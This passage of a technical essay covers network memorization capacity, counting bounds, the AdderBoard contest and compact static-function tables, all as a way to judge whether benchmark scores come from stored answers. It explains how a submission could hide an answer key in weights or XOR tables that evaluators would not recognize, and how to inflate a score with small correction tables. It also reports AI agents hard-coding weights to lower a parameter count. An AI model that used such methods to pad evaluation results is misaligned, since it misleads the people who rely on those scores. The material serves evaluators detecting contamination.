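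Tan, Du and Feng (2026) did vary the conditions in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* LoRA adapts an existing model by training relatively few parameters. The original weights stay fixed, and training adjusts two thin matrices, whose product is added to one of the model's weight matrices. The width of the thin matrices is called the *rank*. For a weight matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a rank-16 adapter has 32,000 trainable parameters, compared with a million in the full matrix.

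Tan and colleagues first trained all the weights of a 2.2-million-parameter model on the same kind of random sequences and found that it stored 3.95 bits per parameter, close to the earlier figure of 3.83 for 32-bit weights. The adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter.

| Study | What training adjusted | Data | Bits per trainable parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | All weights, 16-bit | Random tokens | 3.51 |
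| Morris and colleagues | All weights, 32-bit | Random tokens | 3.83 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Language models | Synthetic facts | About 2 |
| Song and Ye | All weights of tiny networks | Random labels | 0.785 |
| Tan and colleagues | All weights of a small model | Random tokens | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | Adapter, rank 16, all layers | Random tokens | 3.40 |
| Tan and colleagues | Adapter, rank 1, all layers | Random tokens | 2.39 |
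| Tan and colleagues | Adapter, rank 8, attention layers only | Random tokens | 2.03 |

Training time alone makes a large difference. When Tan and colleagues trained all the weights, they measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 3.95 after 256,000. Capacity also depends on which layers an adapter is added to. With about 37,000 parameters in each case, an adapter on the MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately, stored 3.06 bits per parameter, while one on the attention layers, which combine information from different positions, stored 2.03.

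Tan and colleagues trained an adapter on a model with random, untrained weights. It stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the model's fixed output layer could never make any token more than about 2 percent likely. When they added one trainable number that multiplied the model's outputs, storage rose to 3.23 bits per parameter. For an adapter with 197,000 parameters, this is a rise from about 140,000 to 635,000 bits. One number can't hold the additional half a million bits, so the adapter's weights must already have had room for them, but training couldn't use that room until the number was added.

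A model may also store far less than it could. Tan and colleagues trained a 2.2-million-parameter adapter on 2,000 addition problems by showing it the right answers, and estimated that it had stored about 193 bits specific to those problems. The adapter could have held more than four million bits at 2 bits per parameter. When they instead let the model produce its own answers and rewarded the correct ones, it scored similarly on new problems but stored only about 57 bits.

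Memorizing a leaked test is probably more like memorizing random labels than random sequences, because the network is given the question and has to supply only the answer. At 3.51 bits per parameter, a network would need about 8,000 weights to store the MMLU key, and at 0.785 it would need about 36,000. A real network would also need weights to tell the questions apart, and the questions are much longer than four tokens.

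### Storing answers without training

Instead of training a model by gradient descent, an entrant can submit a "weights" file that is just a list of answers, with a few lines of code to read it. Nearly every bit is then available for storage. A file of a million 16-bit parameters holds 16 million bits, or 2 MB, whereas training would store about 3.5 million bits, or 440 kB. If the answer key takes 1 MB, an evaluator who sets L at 440 kB would conclude that the submission can't contain the key, although the file has room for two copies.

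Researchers have hidden data in the weights of neural networks with little loss of accuracy, so good performance on other tasks doesn't prove that a submission contains nothing else. Only the submission's full bit count is a safe upper limit on the information it can hold. Measured capacity is useful for judging whether a network trained in the ordinary way could have memorized a test.

Rylan Schaeffer's 2023 satire *Pretraining on the Test Set Is All You Need* presents a language model with one million parameters that gets perfect scores on a range of academic benchmarks after training on a small dataset made up of those same benchmarks. At 3.51 bits per parameter, the model can store 440 kB, six times the combined size of the five answer keys tabulated earlier. Schaeffer gives the size of the training data as less than 100,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a token carries at most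 15.6 bits, so the whole dataset, questions included, contains at most 1.56 million bits. That is less than half of what a million parameters can store through training, and about a tenth of what they can hold in a 16-bit format. A size bound would therefore give no reason to doubt that the model had memorized the whole dataset.

### Estimating size from recalled facts

Capacity figures can also be used to estimate a model's size from the facts it recalls. A model that recalls many facts nobody could work out must be large enough to store them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, April 2026) uses this idea to estimate the size of commercial models whose developers don't disclose it. A typical question asks for the founding year of an obscure institution. If any year from 1500 to 2025 is plausible, the answer takes about 9 bits.

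Taken strictly, the argument gives a very small minimum model size. Li wrote 1,400 questions, and at 9 bits each the answers would total 12,600 bits, which fit in 3,500 parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter. To get estimates in the billions and trillions, he treats the questions as a sample of all the facts a model might know. He sorted the questions into seven levels of obscurity and tested 93 models of known size, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Average accuracy rose by 15.9 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and size accounted for 91 percent of the variation in accuracy between models. He uses the line fitted to these results to estimate a commercial model's size from its accuracy.

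The estimates are rough, because a five-point change in accuracy doubles or halves the result. When Li left out each of the 93 models in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72 percent of the predictions were within a factor of two of the true size and 86 percent were within a factor of three. His 90 percent prediction interval extends by a factor of about 3.2 in each direction, so the estimate of 4.7 trillion parameters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has an interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

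Refusals also distort the results. A model that declines to answer gets no credit even if it has stored the fact, so Li treats the estimates for cautious models as minimum sizes. His estimate is about 892 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.5 but 236 billion for the later Opus 4.8, a difference he attributes to more frequent refusals. Estimates can also be too high, so the method doesn't guarantee a minimum. Nvidia's Nemotron-70B has 70 billion parameters, but its estimate was about 490 billion.

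The first version had estimated GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion. In May 2026, Sturgeon and Chan reran the analysis in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes* and found two serious problems. The scoring subtracted points for wrong answers, and the code raised any negative score for a level of obscurity to zero, although the original paper said it didn't. This mostly raised the scores of small models, which guess more, and inflated the estimates for large ones. They also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions (9.4 percent) as ambiguous or wrong, often because several researchers shared a name. Correcting both problems lowered the GPT-5.5 estimate to about 1.5 trillion. They didn't consider this figure reliable either, and took the size of the change as evidence that the method depends too much on scoring choices.

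Li agreed with much of this in a reply to Sturgeon and Chan. He said he had produced the paper, code and questions with AI agents in about four days and that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models. His own estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters, depending on the scoring rule and reference models. The revised version no longer penalizes wrong answers, leaves out 89 faulty questions and reports intervals.

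Newer models recall obscure facts no better than older models of the same size, a finding that held up in every variant Sturgeon and Chan tried. On many reasoning tests, by contrast, small models have caught up with much larger predecessors. Li calculated that if factual recall had followed the same trend, accuracy at a given size would have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. The measured rise was 0.13 points, which he could not distinguish from zero. We would expect this if better training can compress skills but not arbitrary facts.

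Still, an evaluator can't use recalled facts to supply L, even when a model is available only through an online service and its files can't be measured. A size bound needs an upper limit on what the files hold, and recall can at best show that the model is large enough to contain an answer key, not that it is too small.

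## How a score translates into a minimum number of stored bits

A submission smaller than the answer key can't contain all of it. But few submissions score 100 percent, and one that scores 90 percent may have stored just enough answers to reach that score. To rule this out, an evaluator needs to know the smallest number of bits needed to reproduce 90 percent of the key.

### Counting short programs

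There are fewer than 2^(L+1) programs of at most L bits. For a fixed set of test questions, a program that makes no random choices always gives the same list of n answers. Programs of this size can therefore produce fewer than 2^(L+1) different lists, whether they look up the answers or work them out.

Now take one of these lists and draw the answer key at random, with K equally likely options for each question. On average the list matches 1/K of the key. The chance that it matches a share a or more, where a is above 1/K, is at most 2^(−n·D), with

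D = log₂(K) − H₂(a) − (1 − a) · log₂(K − 1)

The *binary entropy* H₂(a) = −a · log₂(a) − (1 − a) · log₂(1 − a) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability a. The last two terms of D measure how many keys match the list that well. To pick out one such key, we would have to record which questions the list gets wrong, at about H₂(a) bits per question, and which of the other K − 1 options is correct for each of those questions. A random key takes log₂(K) bits per question, and D is log₂(K) minus the bits per question needed to pick out a matching key.

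The last step is to add up the chances for all the lists. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a rule called the *union bound*. So the probability that any program of at most L bits scores a or higher on a random key is below

2^(L + 1 − n·D)

For MMLU, with 14,042 four-option questions, a score of 90 percent gives D = 2 − 0.469 − 0.158 = 1.373 bits per question, so n·D is about 19,300 bits, or 2.4 kB. The chance that at least one program of 2,400 bytes reaches 90 percent on a random answer key of this size is less than one in 10²¹. For programs of 2,500 bytes, the formula's upper bound on that chance is far above one, so it doesn't limit the chance at all.

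Real answer keys aren't random, but the calculation still applies to a submission that only stores answers, because a storage method that ignores what the questions mean would work equally well for any other key. No such method can fit more than a tiny fraction of all keys into much less than n·D bits. A submission that gets the same score with that few bits has almost certainly used a pattern, either within the key or between the questions and the answers.

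| Score | MMLU (bits) | CIFAR-10 test set (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,914 | 7,370 |
| 70% | 9,032 | 14,897 |
| 80% | 13,495 | 19,660 |
| 90% | 19,273 | 25,359 |
| 100% | 28,084 | 33,219 |

### How errors save space

Lowering the MMLU score from 100 to 90 percent reduces the minimum storage by 31 percent, more than an entrant could save by leaving out answers. An entrant who stores some answers and guesses the rest gets a quarter of the guesses right, so reaching 90 percent means storing 86.7 percent of the key, or about 24,300 bits. This minimum is about 5,000 bits lower because a more efficient code lets the entrant choose where the errors fall.

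For example, a test with seven yes/no questions has 128 possible answer keys. Richard Hamming found a set of 16 seven-bit patterns such that every possible key differs from one of them in at most one place. An entrant can therefore store a 4-bit pointer to the nearest pattern and always get at least six of the seven answers right, averaging 87.5 percent. Storing four of the answers and guessing the other three also takes 4 bits but averages only 78.6 percent.

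Claude Shannon's *rate-distortion theory* gives the minimum number of bits per item needed to rebuild a random sequence with a given share of errors. For K equally likely options and a share 1 − a of errors, the minimum is exactly D. The union bound shows that storing the answers in much less than n·D bits almost never works. Rate-distortion theory shows that on long tests some code comes as close to n·D as we like, so no better counting argument could raise the bound for random keys.

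Like the full keys, these amounts are small enough to fit easily in any ordinary model, so model size can't rule out that the answers were stored. The 19,300 bits for MMLU fit into about 1,200 16-bit weights, and the 25,400 bits for CIFAR-10 fit into about 1,600.

### Adding ten-digit numbers with 36 parameters

The bound is useful when each answer contains many bits and the submissions are very small. One example is AdderBoard, a contest to build the smallest *transformer* (the type of neural network behind current language models) that can add two ten-digit numbers. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who maintains it, began by giving two coding agents the same prompt. Claude Code trained a network with 6,080 parameters, and Codex trained one with 1,644. Entrants have since built much smaller networks, some by training and others by setting the weights by hand.

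An entry must get at least 99 percent of 10,000 random sums right. A script generates the number pairs from the public seed 2025 and adds ten edge cases, such as long chains of carries. The network must have at least one attention layer and produce the answer one digit at a time. The code that runs it must also work for a different task when given different weights.

In April 2026 the smallest hand-coded network on the board had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62. *MicroAdder* (evindor) later reported a trained network with 57. In October *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) described a hand-coded design with five, which an AI agent built from the rules in eight minutes for $1.05. Ganesan lists the previous record as six parameters, a disputed figure, or ten under strict counting.

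The sum of two ten-digit numbers can take about 20 billion values. Sums near the middle of the range are more common than extreme ones, as with two dice, so the entropy is 33.9 bits per sum; it would be 34.2 bits if all values were equally likely. The 10,000 sums contain about 339,000 bits, or 42 kB. Allowing 1 percent of the answers to be wrong lowers the minimum storage only to about 335,000 bits.

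One well-known entry has 36 parameters. Stored as ordinary 32-bit numbers, they would hold 1,152 bits, enough for 34 sums. The entry uses 64-bit numbers instead because it keeps the whole sum in a single value, which requires 11 decimal digits of precision. Its parameters can therefore hold 2,304 bits, enough for 68 sums. The table allows 64 bits per parameter for every entry.

| Entry | Parameters | Bits | Sums that would fit |
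|---|---|---|---|
| First network from Claude Code | 6,080 | 389,120 | All 10,000 |
| First network from Codex | 1,644 | 105,216 | 3,100 |
| Smallest trained network above | 57 | 3,648 | 107 |
| Well-known hand-coded entry | 36 | 2,304 | 68 |
| Best on the board in April 2026 | 10 | 640 | 19 |
| Five-parameter design | 5 | 320 | 9 |

With 32-bit weights, even the first network from Claude Code could hold only 57 percent of the sums.

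The five-parameter network performs column addition. It receives the digits lowest first, with a positional signal that repeats every 11 places, so that one part of the network can combine the two digits in the current column. Another part subtracts the previous column's output digit from the sum of that column's two input digits. The difference is 9 or 10 if the column produced a carry and 0 or −1 if it didn't, and a steep threshold converts it into the carry. The network represents digits as angles on a circle with ten positions, so 7 + 5 lands on 2.

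### Code, constants and the dispute over counting

The comparison with 339,000 bits is valid only if L includes the program code, because the code could contain a 42 kB table. If the whole submission is a 10 kB script, it has 80,000 bits, enough to store 24 percent of the sums, so the score of 99 percent still rules out a table.

Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* describes a similar contest with stricter rules for counting parameters. Frozen parameters count, and so do most other stored arrays. But the file can be as large as 1 MB, which is enough to hold more than 23 copies of the 10,000 sums. Since the size limit doesn't rule out a stored table of answers, the organizers instead inspect the submitted code for forbidden operations and check how the network behaves.

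Moving constants from the parameters into the code can also lower the parameter count. Ganesan's scoring system gave no extra credit below six parameters, and in the next session the agents cut the five-parameter network's count to one by hard-coding the other four weights. They noted that a reviewer might object. A stricter counter counted these constants as weights, which brought the total back to five. Measuring file size avoids the problem because it includes the constants in the code.

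AdderBoard doesn't count fixed sinusoidal position signals as parameters, a convention taken from the original transformer paper. evindor's 57-parameter network has such a signal, with an amplitude of 3.5 and a slope of 0.15 that aren't included in the 57. A designer can choose numbers like these to suit the task, so they can carry information too.

The rules also count a value only once if the network uses it in several places. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains how much the total for the 36-parameter entry depends on such conventions. The network has 95 nonzero weights, or 36 if identity mappings, which copy a value unchanged, don't count. Reusing part of the digit table would bring the total to 28. Further design changes could reduce it to about 22, or about 12 if the numbers that represent the input symbols didn't count. Counting only distinct values, and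 letting the code generate the sequence 0 to 9 without counting it, would make the total almost arbitrarily small. *TinyAdder*, by the same designer, includes a nine-parameter version of this kind, and the designer admits in a code comment that it stretches the rules.

This dispute affects the ranking but hardly changes the size bound, because even 95 separate 64-bit weights hold only 6,080 bits, enough to store 179 of the 10,000 sums.

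The bound doesn't establish that the transformer, rather than the accompanying code, does the adding. Python can add two numbers with a one-byte plus sign, and only the contest's rules about code exclude that. Like Levesque's Book B, such a program can be far smaller than a table of the sums because it contains a working method of addition.

### From a short program to new questions

A related argument gives a guarantee about questions that aren't on the test, provided the test items are drawn independently from the same source as future questions. A program's true accuracy is the share of all questions from that source that it would get right. If a single program is chosen before the test is drawn, then by Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that its score on n items exceeds its true accuracy by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²).

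To cover all programs at once, we allow each program of L bits a failure probability of δ · 2^(−L), where δ is the total risk we accept. As long as no program is the beginning of another, which a short length marker can ensure, these probabilities add up to at most δ. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ · 2^(−L) and solving for ε gives

test accuracy − true accuracy ≤ √((L · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every program at once, so it applies even if the entrant chose the program after studying every test item.

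The idea goes back to *Occam's Razor*, a 1987 paper by Anselm Blumer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, David Haussler and Manfred Warmuth. They proved that a method that reliably finds sufficiently short rules consistent with its examples will predict new examples well. For a program that gets every test item right, the same counting limits the true error rate to (L · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n. If L included only the five-parameter adder's 320 bits, a perfect score on 10,000 random sums would limit its true error rate to 2.3 percent, with 99 percent confidence.

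L has to include the code here too, and the guarantee weakens quickly as L grows. For a complete program of 1 kB, the square-root formula allows a gap of 53 percentage points, so a perfect score guarantees a true accuracy of only 47 percent. At about 3.6 kB, the gap reaches 100 points, and even a perfect score guarantees nothing about true accuracy.

A score can therefore show that a submission did not store the answer key without showing that it will generalize. On AdderBoard, a score of 99 percent rules out a stored table of answers in any submission well below 42 kB, but a submission must be less than a tenth of that size for the score to guarantee anything about its accuracy on new sums. The limits differ because the storage argument uses all 34 bits of each answer, while the guarantee uses only whether each answer is right or wrong. The two limits are much closer on a four-option test.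 For a submission that scores 90 percent on MMLU, a size below about 19,300 bits rules out storage, and a size below about 17,100 bits guarantees a true accuracy above the 25 percent expected from guessing.

A 10 kB adder with a perfect score falls between the two limits. It can't be a table of the test sums, but its size doesn't show whether it can add other pairs correctly. Testing it on new pairs can provide that evidence. Ganesan's scorer tested the five-parameter network on 10,000 further pairs from a seed hidden from the agent, and the network got all of them right. That limits its error rate to less than 0.05 percent with 99 percent confidence, whatever its size. A submission that stores the whole key may also generalize perfectly. For example, a correct adding program with all 10,000 test sums appended can still add any other pair.

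### Errors that random questions rarely reveal

High accuracy on random questions does not rule out errors on rare inputs. The hardest case is a carry that runs through all ten columns. The last digits must sum to ten or more, which happens 45 percent of the time, and each of the other nine pairs must sum to exactly nine, which has a 10 percent chance per pair. The probability of such a carry is 4.5 in ten billion, so a random test of 10,000 sums will almost certainly not include one. AdderBoard also tests edge cases, which partly makes up for this. To train the 57-parameter network, evindor started with 80 percent carry-heavy examples and gradually reduced their share.

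In *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026) ask how many labelled examples are needed to prove a model correct on every input. They start with a correct circuit of simple threshold gates and choose t of its input bits. For each of the 2ᵗ settings of those bits, adding one gate that detects the setting can force a wrong output there and leave the circuit correct everywhere else. Each test example can expose at most one of these faulty circuits, so ruling them all out takes at least 2ᵗ examples, which is more than a million when t = 20. They prove a similar result for transformers with one extra attention head and six extra internal coordinates.

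Such a fault adds very little to a program's size, because specifying the setting that triggers it takes only t bits. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained transformers to recognize correct binary additions. Some made no errors in extensive checks but then made mistakes on a larger test, and the inputs they got wrong often differed between models.

### Compression bounds for language models

Researchers long struggled to get a useful guarantee from the square-root formula for large neural networks, because L was far too large. They call a bound *vacuous* if it guarantees nothing better than random guessing. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023), by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, including some with over 800 million parameters. Lotfi's team treated each whole document as one independent example, and had to compress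 the models so severely that they generated ungrammatical text.

A training set contains far more tokens than documents. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), also by Lotfi and colleagues, uses individual tokens as data points and obtains non-vacuous bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters. Tokens in a text depend on one another, so the simple formula for independent items does not apply. The paper's bound instead limits the average error that would result if each next token were drawn again with the preceding text unchanged.

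In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) tightened this approach by accounting for how much the error varies from token to token. They tested it on Pythia, a family of open language models, with about 20 training tokens per parameter and weights rounded to 4 bits. In a typical calculation with 3-bit weights, the average loss on newly drawn tokens exceeds the training loss by at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). The training loss is around 2 nats, so the guarantee allows the loss nearly to double, to about 3.8 nats, which is still far below the 11 or so from random guessing among 50,000 tokens.

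The newest bounds come from *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026). The method records how to train a network instead of compressing the finished one. A student network generates possible training examples from a shared random seed, and a stronger teacher network selects which ones to use. The record needs to contain only these selections, which take few bits when the two networks make similar predictions. Anyone with the seed and the record can repeat the training and obtain the same student.

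For models trained with 20 tokens per parameter, the record takes roughly one bit per parameter, and this ratio falls as models grow. For billion-parameter models, the resulting guarantees are better than any that 4-bit weights could give, even if rounding to 4 bits did not make the model worse. The guarantees apply only to the student, which approximates the teacher's behaviour, and not to the teacher itself. Qiu and colleagues also calculated the bound for a model trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. The bound was best after about one pass through the data and then worsened, because the record grew faster than the training loss fell.

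These results depend on training sets with billions of tokens and don't carry over to a benchmark. At one bit per parameter, a billion-parameter model has an L of a billion bits. A test would then need about 35 billion independent questions for the square-root formula to limit the gap between test and true accuracy to 10 percentage points, while MMLU has 14,042.

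## Compact tables that do not store the questions

The minimum sizes calculated so far count only answers, because a lookup table can find the right answer without storing the questions. Including the questions would make the calculated size much larger for most tests. If MMLU's 14,042 questions average 300 characters, their text takes 4.2 MB, while the answers take 3.5 kB. An evaluator who counts both would set B 1,200 times too high, and would wrongly conclude that a 100 kB submission is too small to hold the table, even though it has room for 28 copies of the answer key.

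If the questions always arrive in the same order, an entrant can store just the answers in that order. This list fails if the questions are shuffled, but the entrant still doesn't have to store their text. A *hash function* turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text. With 28-bit numbers, 14,042 questions will usually all get different ones. The entrant can store each question's number beside its 2-bit answer, for a total of 53 kB.

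A *static function* stores neither the questions nor their fingerprints. It returns the right answer to every question on a fixed list, but may return anything for other questions. Dillinger, Hübschle-Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Succinct Retrieval and Approximate Membership using Ribbon*, give its minimum size as n·v bits for n questions with v-bit answers, however long the questions are. An ordinary dictionary also has to detect questions that aren't on its list, so it must record which ones are. That record takes up most of the space when answers are short.

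### How the stored bits produce the answers

The simplest design uses the hash function to assign each question to one slot in an array and stores the answer there. This fails when two questions with different answers get the same slot. A static function instead assigns each question to several slots and combines their contents with XOR, an operation that compares two strings bit by bit and gives 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ.

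For example, suppose four questions have the answers B, D, D and A, written as 01, 11, 11 and 00. The table has four two-bit slots, and the hash function assigns each question to two or three of them.

| Question | Slots | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 2 | 01 (B) |
| 2 | 2, 3 and 4 | 11 (D) |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 11 (D) |
| 4 | 3 and 4 | 00 (A) |

The entrant now has four equations in four unknowns, which are easy to solve because any value XORed with itself cancels out. Questions 2 and 4 both use slots 3 and 4, so XORing their equations leaves only slot 2, which must hold 11 XOR 00 = 11. Slot 1 must then hold 01 XOR 11 = 10 (from question 1), slot 3 must hold 11 XOR 10 = 01 (from question 3), and slot 4 must hold 00 XOR 01 = 01 (from question 4). The finished table is 10 11 01 01, which uses eight bits for four 2-bit answers. To answer question 2, the program hashes its text, finds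 slots 2, 3 and 4, and computes 11 XOR 01 XOR 01 = 11, or D.

These eight bits don't identify the questions. If a fifth question hashes to slots 1 and 4, the program computes 10 XOR 01 = 11 and answers D, whether or not D is right. No single slot holds the answer to a question, so an evaluator who reads the file won't recognize the answer key in it.

Some hash functions produce equations that contradict one another, for example by giving two questions with different answers the same slots. The entrant then tries another seed. *Learned Static Function Data Structures* (Hermann, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that a fully random system with as many slots as questions has a solution about 29 percent of the time, so the entrant needs three or four attempts on average. For MMLU, the table takes 28,084 bits, plus a few for the seed. The submission also needs a short program to hash each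 question and combine its slots.

In a fully random system, each question uses about half of all the slots, which makes lookups too slow for a database with billions of entries. Practical constructions use fewer slots per question but need a larger table. *ε-Cost Sharding* (Vigna, 2025) compares the main ones.

| Construction | Space above n·v bits |
|---|---|
| Three random slots, solved by repeatedly setting aside a question that has a slot to itself | 23% |
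| Three random slots, solved by general elimination | About 10% |
| Four random slots, solved by general elimination | About 4% |
| Fuse graphs, a more regular pattern of slots | 10.5% |
| Bumped ribbons, with slots in a narrow window | Below 1% |

Dillinger and colleagues designed bumped ribbons, which keep each question's slots close together so that the equations are quick to solve. The few questions that don't fit go into a second, smaller table.

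Hu, Kuszmaul and colleagues (2025), in *Static Retrieval Revisited*, proved that the unavoidable extra space in a static function shrinks exponentially as each lookup is allowed more time. An entrant with a few thousand test questions can tolerate slow lookups, so a real table can reach n·v bits, not counting the code.

### When some answers are more common

If some answers are more common than others, a *compressed static function* can use fewer than n·v bits, approaching n times the entropy of the answers. In an example from Hermann and colleagues, web addresses labelled good (95 percent), AI slop (4 percent) or phishing (1 percent) need about 0.32 bits each instead of 1.58.

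*CARAMEL* (Coleman, Torres Ramos and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual method, which gives common answers short codewords and rare answers long ones, and sets up one equation for each bit of a codeword. To look up an answer, the program reads bits until it has a complete codeword. On practical tasks such as storing search results and genome data, the paper's tables were 1.25 to 16 times smaller than the alternatives tested.

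A codeword can't be shorter than one bit, which is wasteful if 95 percent of the answers are the same. Newer versions therefore add a *filter*, a small structure that picks out the items with uncommon answers, plus a few others by mistake. A second structure then corrects the mistakes.

Rosch and Ziegler (2026), in *Consensus for Compressed Static Functions*, use a search instead of equations. Suppose a random function returns each answer as often as it occurs in the answer key. For an item whose answer has frequency p, the function is right with probability p, so finding one that works takes about 1/p attempts. Recording which attempt succeeded takes about log₂(1/p) bits, and the average of this over all items is the entropy. Storing each result separately would waste space through rounding. The Consensus method avoids this by chaining many small searches. Each search adds one bit, so it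 has only two possibilities to try. If both fail, the program goes back and changes an earlier choice.

In theory this method can come arbitrarily close to the entropy, but the construction time rises steeply as the overhead falls. Rosch and Ziegler tested it in September 2026 on 10 million items with six different distributions of answers. At their most compact setting, the tables exceeded the entropy by 8.1 to 28.3 percent and took 13 to 49 microseconds per item to build. The compressed static function of Hermann and colleagues, which uses bumped ribbons, exceeded it by only 1.6 to 10.3 percent on five of the distributions and was much faster to build. On the sixth its overhead was 56.5 percent, which Rosch and Ziegler suspect is due to a programming mistake. They conclude that their own version isn't yet competitive in practice.

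For an evaluator, these overheads matter less than the entropy. An entrant can use existing software to build a table whose size is within a few percent of the entropy, so setting B above the entropy isn't safe. This kind of compression saves almost no space on a multiple-choice test such as MMLU, where the correct answers are spread nearly evenly across the options.

### When the questions help to predict the answers

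A compressed static function gives each possible answer the same code for every question, while the *learned static function*, which Hermann and colleagues introduced in October 2025, varies the codes by question. A small machine learning model takes the question and assigns a probability to every possible answer. More probable answers get shorter codes, and the table stores only the code for the right answer. It doesn't need to store which code stands for which answer, because the program can work that out by running the model again at lookup time.

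As with the random sequences used to measure capacity, an answer to which the model gives probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits, or 0.15 bits at a probability of 90 percent. The size of the whole table is

total bits ≈ model size + Σ log₂(1/pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer for question i. Blier and Ollivier's Alice pays the same two costs when she sends Bob a network and then the labels, but Bob decodes the labels as one long message, while a static function can return any single answer on request.

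Hermann and colleagues tested the method on four real datasets. The models had to classify web addresses as phishing or legitimate, patches of land by forest type, network traffic by type of cyberattack, and songs by genre. The figures include the size of the model.

| Dataset | Items | Possible answers | Entropy (bits per item) | Best earlier table (bits per item) | Learned table (bits per item) | Space saved |
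|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web addresses | 235,795 | 2 | 0.985 | 1.027 | 0.053 | 94.9% |
| Forest types | 581,012 | 7 | 1.739 | 1.940 | 0.636 | 67.2% |
| Network attacks | 1,379,274 | 10 | 2.376 | 2.564 | 1.157 | 54.9% |
| Songs | 1,159,764 | 82 | 6.249 | 6.518 | 4.10 | 37.1% |

All 235,795 labels for the web addresses fit into about 1.6 kB, compared with 30 kB in the best table without learning. The two labels are almost equally common, so their frequencies give almost no help in compressing them. The saving comes from 15 features of the address, such as how many digits it has and whether it uses HTTPS.

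The model for songs predicts the right genre only 29 percent of the time, yet the table is still more than a third smaller. A model saves space when it gives the right answer a higher probability than the overall frequencies would, even if its top guess is wrong.

The structure that saves space may have little to do with the skill a test is meant to measure. In the earlier example of a four-option test whose longest option is right 60 percent of the time, each answer takes 1.60 bits instead of 2 once the questions are available. For a test as long as MMLU, a learned static function could use this flaw to store every answer in roughly 2.8 kB, plus some overhead and code, while the answer key takes 3.5 kB. Even if the finished submission were smaller than the key, it would do no better than guessing on new questions without the flaw.

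### From table to predictor

The same data structure can work as a plain table, a compressed table or a predictor, depending on the model inside it. If the model gives every answer the same probability, the structure is an ordinary static function. If the model always uses each answer's overall frequency as its probability, the structure is a compressed static function, which Hermann and colleagues ran as a comparison. If the model is always certain and always right, as a correct adding program would be, the structure needs to store only the model.

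Most useful designs lie between these extremes, and their builders choose the balance that minimizes total size. For the web addresses, the smallest table used a model with 16 numbers, which take up 32 bytes. The model was right on 99.4 percent of addresses held back from training, and the stored codes took up nearly all of the table's 1.6 kB. A network with 851 parameters predicted better and would have cut the space needed for codes by about half, but its weights would have made the total nearly twice as large.

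This is why no size threshold separates a "learned predictor" from a "lookup table". A file's size is the total space used by the model and the stored answers, and the total doesn't show how much each uses. Checking which part of the file is labeled the model doesn't help either, because a network's weights can also store individual answers.

Some current language models contain explicit lookup tables. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) describes Engram, a component that hashes the last few tokens to fetch rows of numbers from large tables, then adds them to the network's calculations. Chen, Li and colleagues report in *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) that these tables take up 203 GB in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, or 40 percent of the model file. When the researchers set all the entries to zero, the model's accuracy on PopQA, a question set that includes many little-known people and works,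 fell from 52.4 to 15.6 percent. The answers were still well formed, but the facts in them were wrong.

Like a static function, Engram doesn't store the phrases it looks up, so every phrase retrieves something, relevant or not. The network uses a *gate*, a number that scales down retrieved rows that don't suit the context. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". Unlike a static function, Engram gets its entries from training, which doesn't guarantee that any particular fact will be correct.

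### Topping up an honest score

An entrant who already has a good predictor needs to store only some of its mistakes. *DeepMapping* (Zhou, Candan and Zou, 2023) describes a database built on this principle. A neural network learns to return the value for each entry, and a correction table lists the right values for the entries it gets wrong. The program checks the table for each request and uses the network's output if the entry is not listed, so it returns the right value for every stored entry. Zhou and colleagues preferred this to enlarging the network until it made no mistakes, because such a network could become larger than the data.

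Suppose an honest classifier gets 90 percent of a test with 10,000 items and ten classes, such as the CIFAR-10 test set. It makes 1,000 mistakes, and its builder wants to report 95 percent, so the correction table has to fix 500 of them. Listing each item's position takes 13.3 bits, and choosing among the nine remaining classes takes another 3.17, for a total of about 8,200 bits. But the order of the list doesn't matter, so the builder only has to specify which set of 500 items to change. The cost is then

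log₂(10,000 choose 500) + 500 · log₂(9) ≈ 2,858 + 1,585 ≈ 4,440 bits

or 0.56 kB. That is as much as 278 16-bit weights can hold.

| Score after correction | Mistakes fixed | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 100 | 1,120 | 140 |
| 95% | 500 | 4,440 | 555 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 7,850 | 982 |

Shuffling the test hardly changes these figures. The builder can use a compressed static function with ten possible values for each item, one for "leave the answer unchanged" and nine for the other classes. If 95 percent of the answers are left unchanged, the entropy is 0.445 bits per item, or about 4,450 bits in total, plus an overhead of perhaps 10 percent.

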